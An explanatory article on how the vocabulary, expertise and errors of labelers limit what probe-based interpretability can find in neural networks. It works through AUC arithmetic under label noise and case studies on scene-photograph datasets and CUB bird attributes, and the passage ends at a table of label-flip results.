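# How the expertise and vocabulary of labelers limit which concepts interpretability can find

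## How a probe finds a concept, and where labelers come in

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network: which properties of an input the network picks up, where in the network they sit, and how they lead to its output. Source code doesn't reveal this, because the network's adjustable numbers, often billions of them, are set by training on examples and not by a programmer. In one large family of methods, researchers choose concepts that people already have words for, such as "striped wing" in a photograph of a bird or "passed pawn" in a chess position. They collect inputs that someone has labeled for those concepts, then search the network for something that varies with the labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability and contrasts it with reverse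 engineering, which first splits a network into parts and then asks what each part does.

The labels have to come from a labeler, which here means a crowd worker, a specialist, a programmer who writes a labeling rule or, more recently, a language model. The labeler's skill, vocabulary and blind spots therefore affect what a researcher reports about the network. The size of this effect varies a lot by domain, and part of it can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

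### Activations, probes and concept vectors

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A list of 2,000 numbers is a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, so every photograph or sentence that goes through the network has a location in each layer's activation space.

For this purpose, a concept is any function that assigns a number to each input, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) define it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Their simplest example equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are counts or continuous scores.

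A probe is a small model that predicts the concept's value from the activations alone. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a direction in activation space, called the concept vector.

A made-up network for bird photographs has only two activations in the layer of interest. Photographs of birds with striped wings have average activations (3, 1), and photographs of birds with plain wings average (1, 1). The easiest way to get a concept vector is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives (2, 0). These numbers are the weights on the two activations, so a photograph's score is twice its first activation. Striped birds score 6 on average and plain birds 2, so a sensible cut-off is 4, halfway between them. A new photograph with activations (2.8, 0.4) scores 5.6 and counts as striped. *How Do Linear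 Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this method on a language model, with 2,304 activations and 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each concept. The other common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

Researchers then test the probe on labeled examples that they kept out of training. One standard measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

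Someone first chooses which concepts will have labels, and these make up the study's concept vocabulary. Labelers then label the inputs to produce the probe dataset, and training turns their labels into a concept vector. The probe is scored against more labels from the same source, so its score measures agreement with the labelers, and it measures agreement with the facts only as far as the labelers were right. For *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of concepts in language models, a language model wrote the examples, and students rather than expert linguists assigned labels. The paper describes some of the examples as quite subjective.

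### What "found" can mean

When a paper reports that a network "has" a concept, it may mean any of several things. The weakest is that a probe can predict the concept from the network's activations. A network can only discard or rearrange the information in its input, so a concept may be predictable simply because it was already plain in the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained the same probes on the raw chess board, and found that each side's piece count was trivially predictable from it. We have reason to think the network computed something only if the probe predicts the concept better from the activations than from the raw input.

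A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Because these tags are random, a probe can only memorize them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the second could memorize nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes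 parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word like "love", which is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, always keeps one tag in them. The paper argues that the best model for a control task is therefore a pure memorizer, and that the task looks nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that was the least selective when measured with control tasks, though the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The idea has survived in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 and 0.26 AUC in two language models.

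A control task does not test whether the labels are correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. That follows only if the labels mark the target property. If the labelers consistently marked a different property, the probe would learn that one, still fail to memorize random tags, and score as highly selective.

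In the strongest sense, a probe has found a concept only if the network uses that concept to produce its output. A probe's score can't establish this, because a probe detects correlation. To test for use, researchers change the activations along the concept vector and check whether the output changes to match. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with birth years in Llama-2-7B, an older language model from Meta. They took the activations for one person's name, replaced the component along the concept vector with the value from another person's, and measured how far the model's predicted decade of birth was from the second person's. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted birth years best, with a mean squared error of 0.07 on a scale where the variance is 1, but swapping along its vector left the decade error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe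 with a penalty on large weights predicted birth years less accurately (0.25), but swapping along its vector reduced the decade error to 7.1.

Along each principal direction of the activations, an ordinary probe's weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance along that direction. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny, so even a slight accidental covariance produces a huge weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. Emneby and colleagues scored their probes on the same names they had fitted them to, so some of the ordinary probe's lead on Llama is probably due to overfitting. But the same failure appeared in a toy network for which they had enumerated every input up to a fixed length, so sampling noise cannot be the cause there.

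Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, got a similar result for a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of a large set. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations changes the answer, although probes recover little about the count from them. So a network may use a concept even if a probe trained on good labels scores low.

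### Three limits that come from the labels

The coverage limit applies when no labeler has named a concept, so nobody can test for it. Sharkey and colleagues write that "concept-based probing can only identify concepts that we were already looking for". They also mention a small network that had learned modular addition, the kind of sum one does on a clock face. A person listing concepts for addition would probably include digits and carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which combines waves of different frequencies, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. A probe for "carry the one" might have failed or picked up a faint correlate, but it would not have revealed the Fourier method.

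A label error is a label that is wrong under the study's own definition. If the study defines "striped wing", a worker makes a label error by marking a plain wing as striped or by failing to mark a striped one. The second kind of error is an omission, and it needs a separate name because many datasets treat an unmarked feature as absent.

In a definition mismatch, every label is correct as defined, but the network represents a different concept from the one the definition describes. McGrath and colleagues found this when they probed AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for the position score of the conventional engine Stockfish 8. The probe did well overall, but its most extreme errors included 12 positions where it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can leave out such captures because a separate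 part of the program searches ahead through exchanges. AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them itself, so neither score was wrong, but they measured slightly different things.

These limits can be hard to tell apart from a probe's score alone. A mediocre score may mean that the network lacks the concept, that the labelers were careless, or that the network represents a similar concept that has no name.

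### What label errors do to the score

The effect of label errors can be calculated exactly, at least in the simple case. Let *a* be the fraction of labeled positives that are really negative, and *b* the fraction of labeled negatives that are really positive. Assume the errors are unrelated to the probe's score, so a striped bird that the labelers missed scores, on average, like any other striped bird. To find how often a random labeled positive scores higher than a random labeled negative, we need to consider four cases, because each of the two labels can be right or wrong.

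| The labeled positive is really | The labeled negative is really | How often | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUC |
| positive | positive | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| negative | negative | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| negative | positive | ab | 1 − true AUC |

Multiply across each row, add up the rows, and the products of *a* and *b* cancel:

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

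Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* and show that it also holds for the average of the error rate on positives and the error rate on negatives.

Suppose a probe has a true AUC of 0.95, 5% of the labeled positives are wrong and 20% of the labeled negatives are wrong. The measured AUC is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.125, or about 0.84. Even a perfect probe would get only 0.875 on these labels. A researcher who did not know about the errors might conclude that the network represents the concept loosely, even though the label errors caused the entire drop from 0.95 to 0.84.

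The fractions *a* and *b* differ from the labelers' error rates, and the difference matters for rare concepts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs show a striped wing and the labelers miss 8 of them. Those 8 are among 988 labeled negatives, so *b* is under 1% and a true AUC of 0.95 still measures as about 0.95. A probe can therefore score high on a rare concept even when labelers missed 40% of its examples. But if the labelers catch all 20 and also wrongly mark 2% of the plain wings as striped, about half of the photographs labeled "striped" are wrong. Then *a* is about one half and the measured AUC drops to 0.73.

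Unlike errors in the answer key, errors in the training labels affect the concept vector itself, and their effect depends on whether they are random. With the difference-of-averages recipe, random errors mix some negatives into the positive average and some positives into the negative one. The difference is multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*) and keeps its direction. In the two-activation example, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, the vector (2, 0) becomes (1.4, 0), which ranks photographs exactly as before. Sampling noise can more easily change the direction of a shorter vector, so a dataset with random label errors has to be larger. Random errors can do more harm with other recipes. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that with many common training objectives, including logistic regression's, the best fit to corrupted labels need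 not be the best fit to clean ones. Still, random errors mainly make a good probe look worse than it is.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern can change the direction of the concept vector. Suppose the second activation in the bird example depends on distance, with value 2 when the bird fills the frame and 0 when it is far away. Half of the 100 striped birds and half of the 100 plain birds are close, and the rest are far away. The labelers spot stripes on every close bird and miss them on every distant one. The labeled positives are then the 50 close striped birds, at (3, 2). The labeled negatives are the plain birds plus the 50 distant striped ones, and their average is (1.67, 0.67). The difference is (1.33, 1.33). The concept vector should point toward stripes alone, but it is rotated by 45 degrees and gives "close to the camera" as much weight as "striped".

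This doesn't show up in the measured score. The crooked probe has an AUC of 1 against the labelers' own answers, because it reproduces their habit of overlooking distant birds, but only 0.875 against the truth. A probe for stripes alone would have an AUC of 1 against the truth but only 0.83 against the labelers' answers, so anyone choosing by measured score would pick the wrong probe. The formula above fails for the crooked probe because the birds the labelers missed are exactly the ones it scores low, which violates the formula's assumption.

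Something similar happens with real images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary probes for 148 objects on the activations of an image classifier. For each object, they then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, such as pictures without a horse that the horse probe had labeled "horse". They trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples, so every positive training label was wrong (*a* = 1 in the terms used above). If the images had been drawn at random from the negatives, the second probe would have learned nothing. It identified the real objects 74% of the time, against 81% for the ordinary probe, on a test where guessing gets 50%. The two concept vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction), while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two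 objects often found in the same room, had 0.44. An ordinary "horse" vector therefore seems to respond in good part to whatever tends to surround horses.

Patterned labeling errors don't always do harm. People mislabel difficult items more often than easy ones, and in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove that under certain conditions a model can still learn to rank items correctly from such labels. Roughly, errors must be most frequent where the true answer is most uncertain, and the labels must carry some signal for every item. The proof also assumes plentiful data and a more flexible model than a linear probe. Labelers who always miss the wing stripes on distant birds break the conditions, because their labels for those birds carry no information about the wings.

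### Experts and novices

We would expect consistent misses of that kind from a labeler who lacks the relevant training. In a 1981 study of how trained and untrained people group the same material, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics doctoral students and undergraduates to sort textbook mechanics problems. The undergraduates tended to group problems by their visible features, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the principle that solves them, such as conservation of energy, so a spring problem and an inclined-plane problem could end up in the same group. If each group of students labeled the problems for a probe, the two concept vectors would differ even if neither set of labels contained errors.

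In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor compared dog experts with bird experts, so each person was an expert on one kind of animal and a novice on the other. Outside their own field, people listed many features for birds or dogs in general but far fewer new ones for a particular species or breed. In their own field, they listed about as many new features for the species or breed as for the general category, and they often named a picture by its species or breed straight away. A novice's list of concepts therefore tends to leave out the finer distinctions, which is the coverage limit. A novice who works from an expert's list avoids that limit but will miss subtle cases more often than obvious ones, so the omissions follow a pattern.

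Neither experiment involved a neural network, and a network's distinctions need not resemble an expert's. The doctoral students sorted by principle because they needed principles to solve physics problems. A network trained only to guess which textbook a problem came from might do well by recognizing springs and inclined planes, in which case the undergraduates' labels would fit it better.

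## Scene photographs: one network described with two label sets

Nearly anyone can name the things in a photograph of a kitchen or a street, so a labeler's training might matter less here than for chess positions or X-rays. Labels for such photographs usually come from Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), a collection that Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colors. Most labels apply to outlined regions of a photograph, and one pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

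Broden combines four datasets: ADE20K and Pascal for objects and their parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset for textures. A program labeled every pixel with one of eleven common color names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and kept only words with at least ten sample images.

### Two methods that use the labels

Network Dissection names individual neurons. In an image network, a neuron produces a map with one activation for each region of the photograph. The method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds in only 0.5% of all regions in the dataset and marks the regions above it. It then compares the marked area with the outlines for each concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If the marked area is 1,000 pixels, the outlines for "lamp" cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both, the score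 is 400/3,600, or 0.11. The method names the neuron after its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary will score poorly or get the name of the nearest available concept. To measure how often this might happen, they used short descriptions of neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, written by people who had looked at the image patches with the highest activations. New raters judged these descriptions and the names from Broden. In the last of the five layers tested, the raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of Broden's names. In the earliest layer, where neurons respond to simple patterns, they accepted 82% of the descriptions and 37% of the names. People described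 one neuron as "horizontal lines", and the method named it "crosswalk".

Broden has only 47 words for textures, which *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) selected from an earlier study of English texture words. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020) asked crowd workers to describe nearly all of the 2013 paper's images in their own words, with five workers per image. Their descriptions contained 655 frequent phrases. Many of these concern color, shape or material rather than texture, but the 47 words clearly leave out much of what people notice.

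*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, or "testing with concept activation vectors". TCAV trains a linear probe to separate images showing a concept from random images, and takes the concept vector from that probe. To test whether "striped" matters for the answer "zebra", it computes, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step along the "striped" vector would raise the network's zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs for which it would. Since any set of images yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

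The example images can come from Broden or a search engine, so whoever picks them acts as the labeler. In one test, 30 images were enough. When Kim and colleagues built a vector for "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, the three most similar showed pinstripes.

### Who labeled the photographs

One person labeled the 25,000 photographs in ADE20K. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) calls her an expert annotator, meaning that she was practiced at labeling, not that she was knowledgeable about whatever the photographs showed. She was evidently Adela Barriuso, one of the paper's authors, who had already labeled the SUN database, the source of some of the photographs. In *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012), she describes doing that earlier work between customers in her clothing shop in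 Palma de Mallorca. She had no training in computer vision, but by then she had outlined more than 250,000 objects.

She had no fixed list of words. English was not her first language, so she kept notebooks of Spanish and English terms, sorted by topic, to keep her labels consistent. ADE20K ended up with 3,169 different labels. For objects she could not recognize or name, she wrote, "it is better to pretend not to have seen them", and she often skipped pictures of laboratories because she did not know what to call the equipment. Such omissions systematically exclude whatever the labeler has no word for. She may have skipped less in ADE20K, which its creators describe as exhaustively labeled.

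She labeled 61 of the photographs again after six months, and on average 82.4% of the pixels got the same label both times. Differences in the outlines accounted for 5.7% of pixels, different names for 6.0% and objects missing from one version for 5.9%. The naming differences came mostly from a few photographs (the median was 0.3%), such as one where she called a large area "snow" one time and "ground" the other.

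Other people agreed with her far less. Two outside annotators with labeling experience each labeled 20 of the photographs, and their labels differed from hers on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the one who agreed with her more, objects left unlabeled made up 35.8% of all pixels and objects given different names made up 14.9%. The outside annotators marked about 16 regions per photograph, while she marked 29. So even in ordinary scenes, which seem to require no special knowledge, the labels depend heavily on who does the labeling, and most of the difference comes from what people leave out.

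In *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues labeled Pascal by giving six in-house annotators a list of 80 words, which they could extend, and having them mark anything they could not recognize as "unknown". The team then checked every annotation. Some of the rules conflict with Barriuso's. A tree behind a window could be labeled both "tree" and "window" in Pascal, whereas her rule for the SUN photographs was to label nothing behind a closed window. Both rules are reasonable, but under Barriuso's a probe for "tree" has to treat some visible trees as absent.

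### The same classifier with two label sets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with labels from ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with labels from Pascal (10,103 images). They first used a simple method that predicts the network's answer from a weighted list of the concepts in the photograph. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

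They then ran Network Dissection, and 123 neurons scored above 0.04 with both label sets. According to the main text, 60 of them got very different names, while the appendix lists 69. The table shows four of these, with each name's score on both datasets.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20K | Its score on ADE20K / Pascal | Name from Pascal | Its score on ADE20K / Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 / 0.000 | horse | 0.011 / 0.171 |
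| 185 | chair | 0.077 / 0.011 | horse | 0.014 / 0.153 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 / 0.005 | bus | 0.000 / 0.279 |
| 337 | water | 0.072 / 0.053 | boat | 0.031 / 0.109 |

A neuron might respond to two things, and each dataset might bring out one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for this and found only 7 of the 69 neurons, including 337, where a name passed the threshold on both datasets. But their check could not have detected a double response in 18 of the 69 neurons. Pascal's labels gave these neurons the name "bus", "train" or "airplane", and all 18 names score exactly zero on ADE20K, most likely because ADE20K uses "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane" instead. This difference in wording does not explain why the two datasets gave neurons different names in the first place, because "autobus" was available for neuron 257 and "tent" still scored higher.

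Finally, they trained TCAV's concept vectors on each dataset for 32 words that occur in both. The probes did well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same word had little similarity. The paper's text gives their average cosine similarity as 0.078 and its table gives 0.087, probably because one is the median and the other the mean of the 32 values in the appendix. Those values range from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". In a layer of 512 neurons, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 0.04 away from zero, so many of the pairs are barely more alike than unrelated vectors.

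The cosine of 0.087 is less damning than it looks. Two probes can give similar answers with very different vectors, because weights along directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the score. Concept vectors also change from one training run to the next, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that they vary more with fewer examples of the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not give the cosine for two probes trained on separate halves of ADE20K. If it were 0.9, 0.087 would be striking, but if it were 0.2, much of the gap would be noise.

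### Labels or photographs?

The experiment cannot show that the different vocabularies of Barriuso and the Pascal team led to the different accounts of the network, because the photographs changed along with the labels. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. Network Dissection's cut-off also changes, because it is set at the top 0.5% of activations on whichever photographs the researcher uses.

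The descriptions of neuron 185 suggest that the choice of photographs matters a good deal. Both datasets have labels for chairs and horses, yet the neuron was labeled "chair" with one and "horse" with the other, so a missing word can't be the reason. Ramaswamy and colleagues also ran a test without concept labels. They replaced the network's last layer and trained a new one, on each set of photographs, to reproduce the original network's scene predictions. It matched 75.7% of them with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, so the two sets of photographs give different results even before anyone labels them. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the differences to the choice of dataset and recommend using photographs that resemble the network's training data.

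A test of vocabulary alone would use the same network, photographs and method, and have the same people label everything twice, once from each of two word lists. A test of skill alone would change only the people. Both tests would also need a baseline for how much the results change by chance.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide the means to calculate such a baseline. Suppose a concept appears in a fraction ρ of *n* randomly drawn images. With probability 1 − δ, the AUC that a researcher measures for a neuron is then within

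√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)*n*) )

of its true value. For "dog", at 95% confidence, this comes to 0.14 on ADE20K and 0.04 on Pascal, although ADE20K has twice as many images. These are upper limits, and the actual error is usually smaller. Yan and colleagues also propose redrawing the dataset at random many times, naming the neuron each time, and reporting a set of plausible names instead of one.

The closest thing to a clean comparison is *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025). It too examines a scene classifier, and it compares ADE20K's human outlines with ones drawn by an image-segmentation model, using the same photographs and word list. The method resembles Network Dissection, except that a name can combine up to three concepts, as in "(cat and white) or dog", and each neuron gets a separate name for each of five ranges of activation.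 Changing only the labeler changed some of the names, which La Rosa and Gilpin attribute to misalignment and to differences in how specific the labels are.

The scores would not have shown which labels were better. In the strongest of the five ranges, the one closest to Network Dissection's cut-off, the average overlap was 0.070 with the human outlines and 0.079 with the machine's. Comparing a person with a model is also weak evidence of how a novice would differ from an expert.

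*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also keeps the images and words fixed, but it compares the labels themselves rather than what they reveal about a network. Vision-language models labeled pictures that already had reference labels. On photographs of celebrities, the best model had precision and recall a little above 67%, so about a third of its labels were wrong and it missed about a third of the concepts present. On simple computer-generated shapes, the best model scored barely above 30% on both measures. How accurately a model labels one kind of image is evidently a poor guide to how accurately it labels another.

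### Concepts that probes and people miss

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" makes sense only if the network can recognize toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear probes for Broden's concepts on another image network's activations. They measured average precision, which is high when a probe ranks images with the concept above those without it, and adjusted it for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "shower" 18.8%. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself.

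They take this as a reason to doubt the explanations, but the labels may account for part of the gap. Some Broden concepts have only ten sample images, and few probes can learn from so little. Missing labels also lower average precision much more than they lower the AUC. If a photograph contains a shower that nobody labeled, a good probe will rank the photograph near the top, where a false positive lowers average precision the most.

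People also had trouble with the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed photographs to 125 crowd workers, who ticked the concepts they could see and then guessed the network's answer from the resulting explanation. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8, 61.0% when it had 16, and 56.8% when it had 32, even though the median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. They guessed correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the list's length, and 60% of the time when they saw only example photographs.

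Fatigue and haste may explain the decline, but longer lists may also contain harder concepts. One list of 32 included "ashcan", "trade name" and "earth". A participant who would call bare soil "ground" might leave "earth" unticked, which would count as a failure to see it. Still, we should expect crowd workers to omit a large share of the labels that apply when they label photographs from a long checklist, as they did for the best-known dataset of bird attributes.

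## Birds: attributes from crowd workers and the effect of label errors

The CUB-200-2011 dataset, or CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took its concept vocabulary from an online tool for identifying birds. This gave them 28 questions, such as the color of the belly or the shape of the wing, with 312 possible answers in total. Each answer counts as a yes-or-no attribute, so belly color supplies 15. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, answered the questions for every photograph and marked whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right.

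Only one worker labeled the attributes in each photograph, and the workers were not birders. Wah and colleagues used the median of five workers' clicks to locate each body part. They warned that attributes and part positions are more open to error and subjective judgment than species names.

CUB's labelers were therefore novices working from an expert's list. The list includes distinctions that birders find useful, which eases the coverage limit, but it also includes words like "rufous" (reddish brown) and "buff" (pale yellowish brown) that many of the workers had probably never used.

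### From 312 attributes to 112

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models on CUB. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the labeled concepts from a photograph, then predicts the species from those concept predictions alone. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a brown wing for a black one can correct that concept and get a new species prediction. Task accuracy is how often the model names the right species, and concept accuracy is how often its concept predictions match the labels.

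Koh and colleagues found the workers' labels noisy. For birds of the same species, some workers might call the belly red and others rufous. The researchers therefore took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked more than half of the crows as black-winged, every crow got the label "black wings". The researchers then dropped any attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312 attributes.

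Voting works very well against errors that workers make independently. CUB has about 60 photographs per species. If 60 workers each had a 20% chance of getting an attribute wrong, the chance that at least half of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. But if a rufous belly looks red to 60% of workers, the vote will be wrong more than nine times in ten, and collecting more labels makes a wrong result more likely. If instead 45% say red and 40% say rufous, neither color reaches half, and the species ends up with no belly color.

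The vote also erases real differences between birds of the same species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that sex and age can change a bird's appearance and that some parts aren't visible in some photographs. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the black tern as an example. Most of CUB's black terns have black underparts, but some have white ones, and the vote labels those black too. A model trained on these labels may identify a white-bellied tern correctly only if it wrongly predicts black underparts, so a user who corrects the concept to "white" can cause the model to misidentify the bird.

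Hidden parts cause a related problem, because researchers often mark a feature as absent when it isn't visible in the photograph. This omits a true attribute, since a black wing is still black when it is out of sight. The same paper tested the effect on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Setting the concepts that weren't visible to zero raised the species error to more than seven times its original level.

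Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with what the workers recorded for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of the image–attribute pairs, and on only about 84% of the pairs where the worker was definitely sure. Hidden parts, variation within species and the workers' own mistakes all contribute to the disagreement.

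The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues matched the voted labels on about 97% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model relying on visible evidence would match only about 82%, so a score well above that must come from recognizing the species and filling in what it usually looks like. The 82% is rough because it counts the workers' mistakes as evidence, but no model can see a wing that is outside the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues limited models to small patches of the photograph, the models used the bird's head to predict attributes of its body, wings and tail. This resembles a definition mismatch, except that the model follows the definition and the reader misunderstands it. In the voted labels, "black wings" means "belongs to a species that mostly has black wings".

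Probes on this dataset have the same problem. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on an ordinary species classifier. The probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. They concluded that it is better to train a model on concepts than to hope to recover them afterwards. But every voted label depends only on the species, so a probe for "black wings" is trained to find a direction that separates the species labeled as having black wings from the rest. A poor score shows that the network does not group species that way, but the network may still detect black wings in an image.

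### Birders and crowd workers

In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) gave the same quizzes to crowd workers and to skilled amateur birders recruited through the Facebook page of eBird, a service for recording bird sightings. Participants named the species in each photograph from a list of 37 sparrows or 32 shorebirds, and could browse example pictures of each species. Overall, the birders' error rates were between a quarter and half of the crowd workers'. The birders also took about 8 seconds per image, while the crowd workers took 19.

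The most common answer among 10 crowd workers was still wrong more than 30% of the time, which is worse than a single birder. If the workers' errors had been random, they would have been spread over dozens of species, and the correct species would usually have been the most common answer. Many workers must have confused the same species, and voting cannot remove errors that many workers share.

The two groups did equally well at clicking on 11 parts of the bird. CUB's attribute questions fall between these tasks, since anyone can find a bird's belly but recognizing its color as buff takes some practice. Van Horn and colleagues did not test attribute questions, so we don't know how much better birders would have done on them.

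Experts also checked CUB's species labels and found 494 errors, a little over 4% of the photographs. About half of these showed birds that belonged to none of the 200 species. Errors at this level in the training images did little harm to ordinary classifiers. On a subset of 40 species, a classifier trained on raw image-search results, about 81% of which were correct, reached the same 78% accuracy as one trained on expert-checked images. Errors in the test images were more serious because they distort the measured accuracy.

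Van Horn and colleagues had experts define the categories for their own dataset, NABirds. The experts divided species by sex, age and plumage wherever these change a bird's appearance, so two species of hawk became six categories. The vote in CUB removes these distinctions, which Van Horn and colleagues say would have been hard to capture without someone who knows birds.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied how sure non-experts are of their answers. They asked 89 online participants to answer all 28 questions for two CUB photographs each, dividing probability among the possible answers. Participants rarely chose "buff", even when it was right, so including the concept in the vocabulary did not ensure that they used it. They also gave too much probability to likely answers and too little to unlikely ones. They disagreed widely about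 wing shape and wing pattern, while eye color seemed easy. They put a good deal of probability on attributes that the filter of Koh and colleagues had removed, so cleaning the labels had also somewhat narrowed the range of concepts they covered.

Collins and colleagues judged these answers against the average of CUB's original labels for the species, so a mistake that both groups of non-experts shared would count as correct. *Minority Reports* (2025) found that ambiguous images and differences in worker skill predict when a worker will disagree with the majority, but it also cannot detect when the majority is wrong.

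### Random flips

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of label errors by adding them deliberately. They started from the voted CUB labels and flipped each one, from present to absent or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They did the same with AwA2, a dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals with 85 attributes. In the main experiments, they trained one half of the model to predict concepts from photographs and, separately, the other half to predict the species from the concept labels.

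| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

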